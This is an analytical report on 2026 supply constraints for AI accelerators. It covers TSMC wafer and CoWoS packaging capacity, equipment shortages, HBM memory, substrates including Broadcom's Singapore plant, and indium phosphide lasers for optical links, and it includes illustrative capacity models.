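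TSMC left its budget unchanged in October, Focus Taiwan reported. It spent $40.6 billion in the first nine months of the year, based on the third-quarter figure in *台积电第三季度净利润创新高，2026年全年美元营收同比增速预期上调至约44%* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 金融界. To reach its budget, TSMC would have to spend between $19.4 billion and $23.4 billion in the last quarter, at least 40 per cent more than in the third.

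TSMC's spending fell in the quarter after it raised the budget. Late equipment deliveries would cause such a drop, since a company normally pays for much of a machine when it arrives. But payments for large projects are uneven anyway, so a single quarter is weak evidence of late deliveries.

Extra spending in July could not have relieved the shortage in 2026. In January, Wei said that the year's spending would contribute "almost none" to supply in 2026 and "a little bit" in 2027. The 10 gigawatts of data centres that one analyst attributed to Broadcom's customers in 2027 therefore depend mostly on what TSMC had built or ordered before 2026.

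### The shortage of tools

At the Arizona ceremony in December, Wei gave a different reason for the shortage. He told customers that he had no spare wafers and had invited the equipment suppliers "because they did not give us enough tools". He added that they "continue to be short of delivery" (Edser, 2026).

Wei singled out Christophe Fouquet of ASML, Prabu Raja of Applied Materials and Tim Archer of Lam Research. 三立新聞網's *沒多餘晶圓了！魏哲家點名3大設備商高層「台積電晶圓不夠去找他們要」* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, describes him joking that customers should remember the three executives' faces and complain to them. Hock Tan of Broadcom was in the audience, along with the heads of Apple, AMD and Qualcomm, according to 東森美洲電視's *台積電鳳凰城P5動土！魏哲家：AI旺產能真的不夠* (2026).

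The three companies supply machines for the steps that a fab repeats for every layer of a chip. The Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that project the pattern, and is the only maker of machines that do this with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. The American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research make machines that deposit thin films and etch them away. A fab needs all these machines in the right proportions, so a late delivery of one type can leave the others idle.

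Wei named companies but not machines, so it isn't clear which tools were scarcest. EUV machines are an obvious candidate because only ASML makes them. Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked about their supply on the April call and mentioned on the July call that ASML had just announced an expansion of EUV capacity for 2028. If EUV machines are the scarcest tools, relief from that shortage is also about two years away. Samsung, Intel and the memory makers buy from the same suppliers, so TSMC can't count on getting every additional machine.

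TSMC's earlier statements fit poorly with the December complaint. In April, Wei said he was very happy with the suppliers' support. *TSMC says AI demand is straining entire supply chain, not just chipmakers* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June he included equipment among the bottlenecks. In July, Huang, the finance chief, said that TSMC worked with toolmakers well in advance and did not foresee "any bottlenecks" to its expansion plans. By September, DIGITIMES's *Weekly news roundup* (2026) was reporting equipment shortages that could slow the industry's expansion.

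The toolmakers may have fallen behind after July. Or Huang may have meant that TSMC would get the tools it had already planned for, while in December Wei wanted more tools than that, though "short of delivery" suggests that some orders were late. Wei was also joking, and the joke shifted blame for the shortage from TSMC to its suppliers in front of its biggest customers. But the reports from June and September make it hard to dismiss his remark as only a joke or an excuse.

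Once builders finish a clean room, the next limit on capacity is the supply of machines to put in it. In 2026, TSMC was moving from the first limit to the second in Arizona. In March, Chiam and colleagues thought the main obstacle was factory space, while the headline of *'Remember his face'* (Shilov, 2026) treats missing machines as the root cause of the shortage. Calling them the root cause seems too strong, but both accounts may have been right at the time.

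### Whether TSMC's caution caused the shortage

Wei's explanation leaves open why TSMC did not start building and ordering tools sooner. In *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 article in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson blamed the company's caution.

1. Cloud companies could sell more AI computing than they had. Executives of Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta had all said so on their latest earnings calls.
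2. The missing input was chips. Wei himself reported cloud companies telling him that TSMC's silicon, and not electricity, was the bottleneck.
3. Because fabs take years to build, the supply of chips in 2026 depends on what TSMC invested several years earlier.
4. TSMC's capital spending fell in 2023 and again in 2024, after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 had set off a rush of investment by the cloud companies.
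5. TSMC therefore held back the growth of AI, and would continue to do so, because its planned spending was still growing more slowly than that of the cloud companies.

TSMC's figures support the fourth step. Its capital spending fell 9 per cent, from $66 billion in 2021 and 2022 combined to about $60 billion in 2023 and 2024. These amounts are calculated from its totals of $167 billion for the five years to 2025 and $101 billion for the last three, and from the $40.9 billion it spent in 2025.

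Thompson does not think TSMC acted foolishly, because nearly all of a foundry's costs are for buildings and equipment and hardly fall when orders do. He objects that TSMC avoids the risk of overbuilding by passing a different risk to its customers, who lose revenue if there are too few chips. He concludes that only competition from Samsung or Intel would make TSMC accept the risk of overbuilding and invest more.

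On TSMC's January call, shortly before the essay appeared, Wei said he was "very nervous" about the budget and that careless investment would be "a big disaster". He had spent months checking with cloud companies that their demand was real. Huang said TSMC would stay disciplined to keep its fabs well used in good years and bad, and that high utilisation was one reason for its high profits.

Depreciation makes an idle fab expensive. Accountants spread the cost of a machine over its expected life and deduct part of it from profit each year, whether or not the machine is running. An analyst's remark on the April call implied a period of about five years for TSMC's equipment. Over five years, $62 billion, the midpoint of the 2026 budget range, would add $12.4 billion a year to TSMC's costs, or about a tenth of its 2025 revenue. The actual charge would be lower at first because buildings depreciate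 more slowly and tools start depreciating only when they enter service.

The argument is strongest about the past, because TSMC would very likely have had more wafers to sell in 2026 if it had spent more in 2023 and 2024. It is harder to say whether TSMC should have known to do so. Phone and PC makers were still buying most of the N3 output at the time, and AI companies moved to the process later, all at about the same time.

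His forecast has held up less well. In January, when he thought the company was holding back investment more than ever, the midpoint of TSMC's planned spending range was 32 per cent above its 2025 spending. By July it was 52 per cent above. Competition may have contributed to the increase, but Wei's answers on that point were inconsistent. In April he said that TSMC plans its capacity around customers' demand and not because of competitors, but in July he said that competition was the first thing he considered.

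The tool shortage also weakens the case that competition would add capacity quickly. Thompson expects TSMC to invest more and a rival's fabs to add further capacity. But if toolmakers are already selling all they can make, a new fab at Intel or Samsung would take machines that TSMC would have used. Total capacity would then grow only after the toolmakers expand, and like TSMC, they have to invest years ahead for orders that may not last. TSMC may be partly to blame for the shortage, because its flat spending in 2023 and 2024 gave toolmakers little reason to prepare for a boom.

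### How much capacity it pays to build

Economists study this kind of decision with the newsvendor model, named after a seller who has to buy the day's newspapers before knowing how many people will want one. Let K be the capacity TSMC builds and D the actual demand. C<sub>u</sub> is the profit lost on each wafer TSMC could have sold but couldn't make, and C<sub>o</sub> is the cost of each wafer of idle capacity.

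One more wafer of capacity gains C<sub>u</sub> if demand exceeds K, and costs C<sub>o</sub> if it does not. It pays to keep adding capacity until the expected gain equals the expected cost:

C<sub>u</sub> × P(D > K) = C<sub>o</sub> × P(D ≤ K).

As the two probabilities add up to 1, the best capacity is the one for which

P(D ≤ K) = C<sub>u</sub> / (C<sub>u</sub> + C<sub>o</sub>).

Suppose a wafer sells for $20,000. At TSMC's 2025 gross margin of about 60 per cent, it costs $8,000 to make. Assume that $5,000 of this is for the building and tools, which TSMC pays for whether or not it makes the wafer, and $3,000 is for materials and other costs it can avoid. TSMC then loses $12,000 in profit for each wafer that customers want but it lacks the capacity to make, and $5,000 for each wafer's worth of capacity it doesn't use. Expected profit is highest when the chance of having enough capacity to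 meet demand is 12,000/17,000, or 71 per cent. If demand follows a bell curve around 100,000 wafers a month, with a standard deviation of 20,000, the most profitable capacity is about 111,000 wafers a month.

On these numbers, TSMC should build more capacity than it expects to sell, which is not a cautious policy. The result changes if customers have no other supplier, because an order that TSMC can't fill this year may come back next year. Most of the profit is then delayed rather than lost. The table shows the effect if three-quarters of that profit comes back, and the effect if customers agree to pay four-fifths of the cost of idle capacity. All the figures except the margin are invented.

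| Situation | Cost of a missing wafer | Cost of an idle wafer | Best chance of covering demand | Capacity per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC pays for idle capacity, unfilled orders go to a rival | $12,000 | $5,000 | 71% | 111,000 |
| TSMC pays for idle capacity, most unfilled orders come back | $3,000 | $5,000 | 38% | 94,000 |
| Customers pay most of the idle cost, most unfilled orders come back | $3,000 | $1,000 | 75% | 113,000 |
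| Customers pay most of the idle cost, unfilled orders go to a rival | $12,000 | $1,000 | 92% | 129,000 |
| TSMC and its customers decide as if they were one company | $72,000 | $5,000 | 94% | 130,000 |

In the last row, each missing wafer also costs the chip designer and the cloud company a combined $60,000 in profit. At the 13.7 TPUs per wafer that Chiam and colleagues estimated, that is less than $4,400 per accelerator. The industry as a whole would want 130,000 wafers a month, while a TSMC without serious rivals would build capacity for 94,000. This gap is what Thompson complains about, and it can arise even if TSMC has not made a mistake.

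The table also supports his point about competition, since a rival that takes the unfilled orders raises the best capacity from 94,000 to 111,000. Customers can raise it to 113,000 without any rival if they cover most of the idle cost, either by committing to volumes years ahead or by paying in advance. If they covered the whole cost, C<sub>o</sub> would be zero and the formula would give a probability of 1, so TSMC would build for the highest demand anyone thought possible. In practice, it would run out of tools before reaching that capacity, and it would also have to trust its customers to pay in a slump.

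The model assumes that demand is a single draw from a known distribution. TSMC does not know the distribution. It has only customers' forecasts, which it thinks add up to too much and which may all be wrong in the same direction because they rest on the same expectations about AI. The model also leaves out other uses for idle tools. TSMC can move work among N7, N5 and N3, so a slump at one node would not leave all of that node's machines idle. N2, which is receiving much of the new investment, is not part of that arrangement, so each wafer of unused capacity there would cost more.

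## Packaging, memory and substrates

A compute die fresh from a TSMC fab cannot yet run an AI model because it holds little memory and its contacts are too fine for a circuit board. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that TSMC makes the dies about 16 weeks before a finished chip ships and packages them about 8 weeks before. By the packaging stage, the designer also needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and substrates, which come from other companies.

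### How CoWoS works

1. TSMC makes the layer of fine wiring, called the interposer, on a 300 mm wafer. In the original version it is a thin sheet of silicon with copper wires on top and copper-filled holes running through it. A newer version puts small silicon bridges only where two dies meet and sets them in resin, because a large sheet of silicon breaks easily.
2. Machines place the compute dies and HBM stacks on the interposers while these are still part of the wafer. TSMC and the memory makers test the parts beforehand, since one bad part can ruin the whole package.
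3. Heat melts tiny bumps of solder under each part and bonds it to the wiring. Resin then fills the gaps and holds everything in place.
4. TSMC grinds the wafer from below until the copper-filled holes are exposed, adds larger solder bumps and saws the wafer into separate modules.
5. A machine solders each module to its substrate and fits a metal lid that spreads the heat. Silicon and substrate expand by different amounts when they get hot, so a large module can warp and lose connections.
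6. Testers run the finished chip to check that all the parts work together.

On TSMC's July 2026 call, Wei said that testers, which are used in the last step, were also scarce because some customers' products needed more of them. He said TSMC was having to spend more on them.

TSMC's CoWoS packaging process rarely fails, according to Chen's *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (2026). Each failure is expensive because it wastes good compute dies and memory, but eliminating failures would raise output by only about 2 per cent. To package many more chips, TSMC needs more machines and floor space.

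### Why larger packages use up capacity

TSMC counts CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, but these wafers carry interposers instead of transistors. The number of accelerators per wafer depends on the size of the interposer.

Suppose an accelerator has two compute dies of 800 mm² and eight HBM stacks of 120 mm², which together cover 2,560 mm². With gaps and margins, the interposer might measure 54 mm by 54 mm. This design is close to the limits of 2,500 mm² of silicon and eight HBM stacks that Broadcom gave for ordinary packages of this type in an announcement republished by TechPowerUp.

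The saw cuts straight across the wafer, so the interposers have to sit in a grid. With a 3 mm rim left unused, a wafer has room for 16, in rows of two, four, four, four and two. A design with four dies and 16 HBM stacks needs an interposer twice as large, 108 mm by 54 mm. Two of these fit side by side in each of the three middle rows. The outer rows have room for one each, but only in the centre, where the cut between the two columns would go through it, so the wafer yields six.

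| | Two-die design | Four-die design |
|---|---|---|
| Size of interposer | 54 × 54 mm | 108 × 54 mm |
| Packages per wafer | 16 | 6 |
| Compute dies per packaging wafer | 32 | 24 |
| Packaging wafers for 1 million compute dies | 31,000 | 42,000 |

Doubling the size of the package cuts the number that fit on a wafer by more than 60 per cent. A customer needs half as many of the larger accelerators for the same computing power, but uses a third more packaging wafers.

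Designers are moving toward larger interposers. TSMC measures interposers in reticles. One reticle is the largest area a lithography machine can expose at once, about 858 mm². The two-die interposer above is 3.4 reticles and the four-die one is 6.8. According to 张, Wei said in October that TSMC was making five-reticle packages in volume and developing nine- and 14-reticle versions. A square 14-reticle interposer would have sides of about 110 mm, and a wafer would yield only two.

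TSMC's answer is CoPoS, which replaces the round wafer with a rectangular panel. A 300 mm by 300 mm panel has 27 per cent more area than a wafer but would hold four of those interposers. However, CoPoS will not relieve the current shortage. TrendForce's *TSMC CoWoS Supply-Demand Gap Reportedly Seen Narrowing from 20% to 10%* (2026) puts pilot production in mid-2027 and full-scale production in 2028 to 2029.

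### CoWoS capacity and who has it

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so the figures below are estimates by outsiders.

| Date | TSMC's CoWoS capacity (wafers per month) |
|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | 120,000–140,000 |
| 2027 | At least 200,000 |
| 2028 | 260,000 |

Epoch AI compiled the first three rows from the trade site SemiWiki and the research firm TrendForce. The range for 2026 comes from investors quoted in June by the Taiwanese newspaper Economic Daily News, as TrendForce reports. In March, *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026), a report by the market research firm IDC, gave TSMC's target as 125,000, which fits that range. The 2027 figure is market talk reported in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026). The last figure is from *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (AsiaAI.FYI,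 2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report that also estimates 130,000 for the end of 2026.

TSMC itself gave only a growth rate for CoWoS capacity. At its technology symposium in May, it forecast growth of more than 80 per cent a year from 2022 to 2027, according to TrendForce, or about 19-fold over five years. If capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month in 2027, that rate implies a little over 10,000 in 2022, which is consistent with the table.

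Packaging can grow faster than wafer production because the wires in an interposer are much wider than those in a compute die, and TSMC does not need EUV machines to make them. Chen puts the wait for packaging tools at seven to nine months, so a tool ordered in July 2026 would arrive between February and April 2027. In July, toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders among them.

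Nvidia takes about half of the CoWoS capacity. Zuhair, in *NVIDIA Alone Has TSMC's Advanced Packaging Lines Booked for Several Years Ahead*, cites a DIGITIMES estimate that Nvidia reserved 800,000 to 850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, followed by Broadcom and AMD. Digital Citizen's *AMD CoWoS Demand Could Surge in 2027* puts Nvidia's share of 2026 demand at about 53 per cent and AMD's at 9 per cent, or 130,000 wafers. Digital Citizen's figures imply total demand of about 1.4 million wafers and Nvidia demand of about 770,000, slightly below the DIGITIMES range.

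Neither article gives a figure for Broadcom. Nvidia's and AMD's shares leave about 38 per cent for everyone else, including Amazon. If Broadcom ranks second, its share is between 9 and about 38 per cent.

Digital Citizen expects AMD to need 530,000 wafers in 2027, or 20 per cent of demand, which implies a total of about 2.65 million. The numbers appear to come from Morgan Stanley. According to *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation* (Yang, 2026), the bank expects AMD's share to rise because AI agents need more ordinary processors, some of which now also use CoWoS.

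One analyst counted 10 gigawatts for Broadcom's customers in 2027. At 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, 16 packages per wafer and a yield of 98 per cent, they would need about 425,000 packaging wafers, or 16 per cent of the total above. On the earlier estimate, the same accelerators would take between a quarter and a third of TSMC's N3 wafers. Packaging therefore looks like a smaller obstacle for Broadcom than compute dies, unless its customers move quickly to larger packages.

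### Work for outside packagers

Other companies can take over some of this work. TrendForce reports that TSMC's partners would add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, bringing the industry total close to 200,000. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers a month during 2027 and its partners keep up this rate, the industry could package about 2.6 to 2.7 million wafers that year. That would roughly match Morgan Stanley's demand estimate of 2.65 million, although the bank may have based that estimate partly on what it expected TSMC to supply.

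According to Chiam and colleagues, ASE, its subsidiary SPIL and Amkor have done such work before. Nvidia, for example, turned to Amkor to package H200 accelerators for China. By September, according to AsiaAI.FYI, Nvidia and cloud companies were also looking to the Taiwanese foundry UMC. According to the headline of an October report, 三立新聞網's *台積電Q3營收再創佳績 CoWoS再找「這家」當幫手！* (2026), TSMC had found another company to help with CoWoS. That company appears to be the American foundry GlobalFoundries. In July, Chen (2026) reported in *AI strains mature-node and packaging capacity* that the overflow had also let packaging companies raise their prices.

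Intel's alternative, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges in the substrate under the edges of neighbouring dies, so the package needs no interposer. Chiam and colleagues say that Amazon's Trainium and Google's TPU are adopting it to different degrees. EMIB reduces the load on CoWoS lines but makes the substrate harder to produce.

Wei told analysts in July that he welcomed Intel's competition. TSMC earns most of its money from wafers, and customers have little reason to buy more wafers if they can't get the dies packaged. His welcome is good evidence that the packaging shortage was real, since a company with spare packaging capacity would be unlikely to send customers to a rival.

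### High-bandwidth memory

HBM is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers and phones. A memory maker thins eight or 12 DRAM chips, stacks them on a base die and connects them through copper-filled holes. Three companies make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the United States.

These companies can make HBM or ordinary DRAM with the same wafers and clean rooms, but they get much less memory per wafer from HBM. The holes and the wide connection to the processor take up space on each chip, and one faulty chip can spoil a stack. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM, and nearly four times as much for HBM4, which the industry began adopting in 2026.

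Their figures also imply that HBM makes up about 9 per cent of the DRAM bits that customers wanted in 2026. If each HBM bit takes three times the wafer capacity of an ordinary DRAM bit, HBM needs 22 per cent of all DRAM wafers. At four times, it needs 28 per cent.

A slump in phones and PCs therefore frees less HBM than one might expect. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 10 per cent fall in shipments of consumer devices would release about 11 billion gigabits, or 3 per cent of DRAM demand. If memory makers switched all of that capacity to HBM, they would get only a quarter to a third as many bits, enough to raise HBM supply by 8 to 11 per cent. The memory makers had probably already planned for a fall of this size.

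Each accelerator also needs more memory. Nvidia's Rubin has 50 per cent more high-bandwidth memory (HBM) than its original Blackwell, and one version of Google's next TPU uses stacks of 12 memory chips instead of eight. Nvidia also wants HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each of a stack's 2,048 data connections, or about 2.8 terabytes per second per stack. In March the three memory makers were struggling to reach that speed with acceptable yields, and Micron was behind the other two.

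Prices made the shortage worse. HBM used to be more profitable than ordinary DRAM, which gave memory makers a reason to shift wafers to it. But they sell HBM under contracts at agreed prices, and the price of ordinary DRAM rose sharply. Chiam and colleagues found that by March the margins on ordinary DRAM were close to or above those on contracted HBM. A company that wanted extra HBM would probably have to pay more than the contract price, and they expected this to show in the negotiations for 2027.

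Memory makers' profits suggest that prices stayed high. Wei said in July that he was jealous of a memory company's 86 per cent gross margin, when TSMC's was 67.7 per cent. The 86 per cent margin covers all of the company's memory, so it is only indirect evidence about HBM.

Broadcom buys the HBM for its accelerators and resells it as part of the finished product, at a lower margin than it earns on its own designs. It expected a gross margin of about 73 per cent for the quarter to early November, down from 78 per cent a year earlier. The finance chief, Amie Thuener, attributed the fall to XPUs making up more of Broadcom's sales and containing more memory, according to StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of the September results call. Tan added that customers also have to find ordinary memory for their servers, which Broadcom does not necessarily supply. Without that memory,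 an accelerator can sit idle even if it has all its HBM.

### Substrates and Broadcom's plant in Singapore

A substrate maker starts with a stiff core that contains glass cloth, a material also used in circuit boards. It adds thin layers of insulating film and copper wiring to both sides, and drills tiny holes with a laser to connect the layers. Larger packages need larger substrates, usually with more layers, so each substrate takes more factory time and has more chances to fail.

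This reduces output quickly. In an example with invented numbers, a factory works on square panels with 500 mm sides, and 99 per cent of substrates survive each layer.

| | Two-die design | Four-die design |
|---|---|---|
| Side of substrate | 80 mm | 110 mm |
| Substrates per panel | 36 | 16 |
| Layers | 14 | 20 |
| Yield | 87% | 82% |
| Good substrates per panel | 31 | 13 |
| Good substrates in the time a 14-layer panel takes | 31 | 9 |

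The factory's output falls by about 70 per cent. Each of the larger packages holds twice as many compute dies, but the factory still supports about 40 per cent fewer dies than before. Substrates can therefore run short even if the number of accelerators does not rise.

Tan named substrates as a bottleneck on the September call, alongside leading-edge wafers and HBM. He did not explain the "specific issues" with substrates that had led Broadcom to build its own capacity in Singapore with partners. He said the plant would start in fiscal 2027 and guessed that it would "address a key part of our supply bottlenecks" (StatementDog). Broadcom's fiscal 2027 began in early November 2026. Charlie Kawwas, who runs its chip business, said on the same call that substrate production would begin shortly.

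One of the partners seems to be Powertech Technology, a Taiwanese packaging company. TrendForce's *Broadcom Targets $115B AI Revenue in FY27, Nearly 2X FY26* (2026) cites a July report that Powertech planned to invest $400 million in a joint venture with Broadcom in Singapore. The venture will make finer wiring for substrates with an additive process, which deposits copper only where a wire should run. The usual alternative, etching the wires out of a full sheet of copper, limits how narrow they can be.

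A substrate with fine enough wiring could perform some of the interposer's functions, which would also make Broadcom less dependent on CoWoS. Blayne Curtis, an analyst at Jefferies, asked about this on the call, including whether any XPU would use the Singapore plant. Tan discussed only substrates in his answer and named no product.

Broadcom has not said how many substrates the plant will make. New substrates must pass long reliability tests before a customer accepts them, so a start in fiscal 2027 may bring little volume until late that year. Tan said Broadcom had already secured the supply for its 2027 forecast of about $115 billion in AI revenue, and that demand was even higher. The plant may matter most for that extra demand and for 2028, when Broadcom expects its AI revenue to double again.

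### Which was tightest in 2026

Packaging and HBM both limited AI chip production in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90 per cent of the world's CoWoS packaging capacity and HBM that year, but only about 12 per cent of the most advanced wafers. They could take wafers from phone makers, but other buyers had little packaging capacity or HBM to take.

By March 2026, memory looked tighter than packaging. Chiam and colleagues called memory the next big constraint after N3 wafers, and described CoWoS as "tight but easing". They reasoned that TSMC had no reason to build packaging lines for dies it could not make. Memory prices support their view. Their article does not treat substrates as a constraint.

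By the summer, packaging seems to have become the main bottleneck. In June TrendForce reported that demand for CoWoS exceeded supply by around 20 per cent. A month later Wei said that TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth". TSMC was getting more wafers out of its fabs than it had planned, which may have moved the bottleneck to the packaging lines. The evidence for this period is stronger for packaging than for memory, because Wei described an actual limit on his customers, whereas memory makers' profits show only that buyers were willing to pay a lot.

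In September, Tan said that any of the inputs could become the bottleneck at different times, but substrates were the one for which he announced a new plant as a remedy. Companies rarely enter such a specialised business if their suppliers can deliver enough, which suggests that Broadcom's could not. Other chip designers may have had better access to substrates.

Packaging remained short across the industry. In mid-September, Chen (2026) reported in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* that TSMC still could not meet demand for packaging. On 12 October, Tan said that Broadcom was overcoming its memory shortage. Two weeks later, Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relayed a report, unconfirmed by TSMC, that the company might raise its packaging prices by up to 20 per cent. In June, investors had expected the CoWoS shortfall to halve to about 10 per cent by the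 end of the year. A price rise would not rule that out, but it would suggest that customers still had few alternatives.

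## Lasers for the optical links between AI chips

Packaged accelerators exchange data over copper cables at very short distances and over optical fibre at longer ones. Each fibre link needs at least one laser at each end.

### Why copper is not enough

An electrical signal weakens as it travels through copper, and it weakens faster at high frequencies. Engineers approximate the loss per metre, in decibels, as

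loss = a√f + bf,

where f is the frequency and a and b depend on the cable. The first term arises because fast-changing currents crowd into the surface of the wire, and the second because the insulation absorbs energy. If the receiver can tolerate a fixed total loss, doubling the frequency cuts the cable's reach by 29 per cent when the first term dominates and by half when the second does. A cable that works over 2 metres at 100 gigabits per second would therefore reach between 1 and 1.4 metres at 200.

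Borecraft's *TSMC's silicon photonics capacity is the next AI bottleneck*, a blog post drafted with AI assistance, gives the reach of an unpowered copper cable as barely a metre at 224 gigabits per second. The post is weak evidence on its own, but the figure is consistent with the formula.

A metre is long enough for many links inside a rack but too short for most links between racks. Lumentum, one of the largest laser makers, distinguishes three kinds of network in its article *The Backbone of AI Infrastructure*. Scale-up links join accelerators that work closely together, scale-out links connect the wider cluster, and scale-across links run between buildings. In 2026 scale-up links were still mostly copper, and optical transceivers carried much of the rest.

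### Inside a transceiver

A 1.6-terabit transceiver usually has eight lanes of 200 gigabits per second each. The data pass through these parts:

- The DSP encodes the electrical signal as a series of four voltage levels. Each level represents two bits, so a lane sends only about 100 billion levels per second.
- The driver amplifies this signal to the voltage that the modulator needs.
- The laser produces a steady beam of infrared light.
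- The modulator varies the brightness of the beam to match the four levels, and a lens directs the light into a fibre.
- At the far end, a detector turns the light into a tiny current. An amplifier strengthens it, and another DSP works out which level was sent and corrects errors.

One DSP can serve all eight lanes of a transceiver, but the transceiver may need eight lasers. If it does, a manufacturer with only seven can't ship the module.

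### The three types of laser

Broadcom makes three types of laser for these links.

| Laser | How it produces the signal | Material | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCSEL (vertical-cavity surface-emitting laser) | The current through the laser varies its brightness directly | Gallium arsenide | Links of tens of metres |
| EML (electro-absorption modulated laser) | A modulator on the same chip absorbs some of the light | Indium phosphide | Links from hundreds of metres to several kilometres |
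| Continuous-wave (CW) laser | It shines steadily, and a separate silicon chip modulates the light | Indium phosphide | Silicon photonics, over similar distances to EMLs |

Silicon is a poor light source, so the laser has to be made from another material. Crystals grown on indium phosphide can emit light at a wavelength of about 1.3 micrometres, where pulses spread very little in glass fibre. Vertical-cavity surface-emitting lasers (VCSELs) use a shorter wavelength that suits only short links, but they are cheaper, and because they emit from the surface of the wafer, the maker can test them before cutting it up.

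Silicon photonics puts the modulators and light channels on a silicon chip that an ordinary foundry can make. The laser is then simpler because it needs no modulator, and one laser can feed several lanes.

Futurum Group's *Coherent Q2 FY 2026* reports that EMLs and silicon photonics would lead in 1.6-terabit transceivers, and that VCSEL versions would increase in the second half of 2026. VCSELs could therefore ease demand for indium phosphide, but only on the shorter links.

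### How many lasers an accelerator needs

The number of transceivers a cluster needs depends on the design of its network. Broadcom's Tomahawk 6 switch handles about 100 terabits per second, enough for 64 ports of 1.6 terabits. If each accelerator has one such port, and the cluster has a standard tree of switches with the same total bandwidth at every level, two levels can connect up to 2,048 accelerators and three levels up to 65,536. Such a network needs one link per accelerator at each level, with a transceiver at both ends.

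The table assumes one EML per lane, or one CW laser for every two lanes.

| Network | Transceivers per accelerator | EMLs | or CW lasers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels, all optical | 4 | 32 | 16 |
| Three levels, all optical | 6 | 48 | 24 |
| Three levels, copper from accelerator to first switch | 4 | 32 | 16 |

At 1.5 kilowatts per accelerator, as assumed earlier, a gigawatt of data-centre capacity with the three-level optical network would need 4 million transceivers and 32 million EMLs. Halving each accelerator's bandwidth would halve both numbers.

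This is probably too high for many of Broadcom's customers. Google, for example, connects its TPUs in a three-dimensional grid. If copper joins the TPUs inside each 4 × 4 × 4 block, only the links through the block's six faces need to be optical. Each face has 16 links, so a block of 64 TPUs has 96 optical links, or 1.5 transceivers per TPU, plus those for the ordinary data-centre network. Optical circuit switches redirect light without turning it into an electrical signal, so the switches need no transceivers.

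### Why laser output grows slowly

With invented but plausible numbers, a 3-inch indium phosphide wafer has room for about 30,000 laser chips of 0.15 mm² each. If half of them work, about 2,100 wafers would supply the 32 million EMLs in the example. The accelerators would need 46,000 much larger wafers from TSMC, on the earlier estimate without spare circuits. The area of indium phosphide is therefore a smaller obstacle than the time and equipment each wafer takes.

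A laser maker uses hot gases to grow very thin crystal layers on a blank wafer. The thickness and composition of these layers determine the laser's wavelength, so a small error can spoil the whole wafer. An EML's laser and modulator need different layers, so the maker usually etches away part of the first set and grows another in its place. The maker also forms a fine grating in the crystal to keep the laser at one wavelength.

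EMLs and most CW lasers emit from the edge of the chip, so technicians have to split the brittle wafer into bars and coat the exposed edges before they can test the lasers fully. They then run the chips hot to find those that would fail early. They may find a fault in the first crystal layer only after all these steps.

Buyers are slow to accept a new supplier because failures add up in a large cluster. The three-level network with 65,536 accelerators would contain 3.1 million EMLs. If one in a thousand failed each year, operators would face almost nine failures a day, and each could interrupt a job running on thousands of accelerators. Buyers also have to wait for durability tests, and a 5,000-hour test takes about seven months.

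This helps explain how lasers could be short in March even with several suppliers. Lumentum and its American rival Coherent hold most of the world's indium phosphide capacity, according to James (2026), in *Lumentum CEO warns of impending bottleneck on critical material*. New Chinese factories could add competition, which Lumentum's chief executive, Michael Hurlston, has an obvious interest in playing down. In August he said the factories had not yet had any real effect and credited his company's better technology and yields, according to the summary in Statementdog's *Lumentum Holdings Inc. (LITE) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript of Lumentum's results call.

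Switching to faster lasers offers some relief, because one 200-gigabit EML carries as much data as two 100-gigabit ones, halving the number of lasers needed for the same traffic. In mid-2026, Lumentum still sold mainly 100-gigabit EMLs, but it expects the faster type to make up at least half of its EML shipments by mid-2027.

### The size of the shortage

The laser shortage began before Broadcom's briefing. In November 2025, Coherent, which makes both lasers and transceivers, told investors that a lack of indium phosphide lasers had held back its data-centre growth (AllMind's *COHR Q1 2026 Earnings Call*). This is good evidence because the company was admitting to lost sales. At about the same time, Lumentum said its indium phosphide fab was fully allocated but that better yields and throughput would add about 40 per cent to its unit capacity over the next few quarters (AllMind's *LITE Q1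 2026 Earnings Call*).

The extra output did not meet demand. On 12 March 2026, twelve days before Ramachandran spoke, Hurlston was quoted as saying Lumentum was sold out until the end of 2027 (Phillips, 2026, *Lumentum CEO*). MarketBeat reported that in May the company put the gap between supply and demand at more than 30 per cent and was deciding how much each customer would get.

EMLs, CW lasers and high-power lasers were all in short supply by August, according to Semiconductor Today's *Lumentum's quarterly revenue more than doubles year-on-year to over $1bn* (2026). Lumentum expected to make over 50 per cent more EMLs in the last quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, but still to be well short of demand at the end of the year. The gap between supply and demand was widest for high-power lasers, which supply light to optics placed close to the processor. Pump lasers, which boost signals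 on long fibres between data centres, were also sold out.

Hurlston gave still higher figures in an interview in Tokyo on 9 October. According to 张, in *Lumentum CEO：公司光学器件售罄至2029年，部分产品需求缺口达70%*, he said that Lumentum was sold out until early 2029. He said supply would fall about 70 per cent short of demand for some products until next year, and 30 per cent short for others until 2028.

A company that can meet 70 per cent of demand has to raise output by 43 per cent to catch up, while one that can meet only 30 per cent has to more than triple it. Lumentum's planned growth in EML output would have closed a 30 per cent gap if demand had stayed the same, but demand kept rising.

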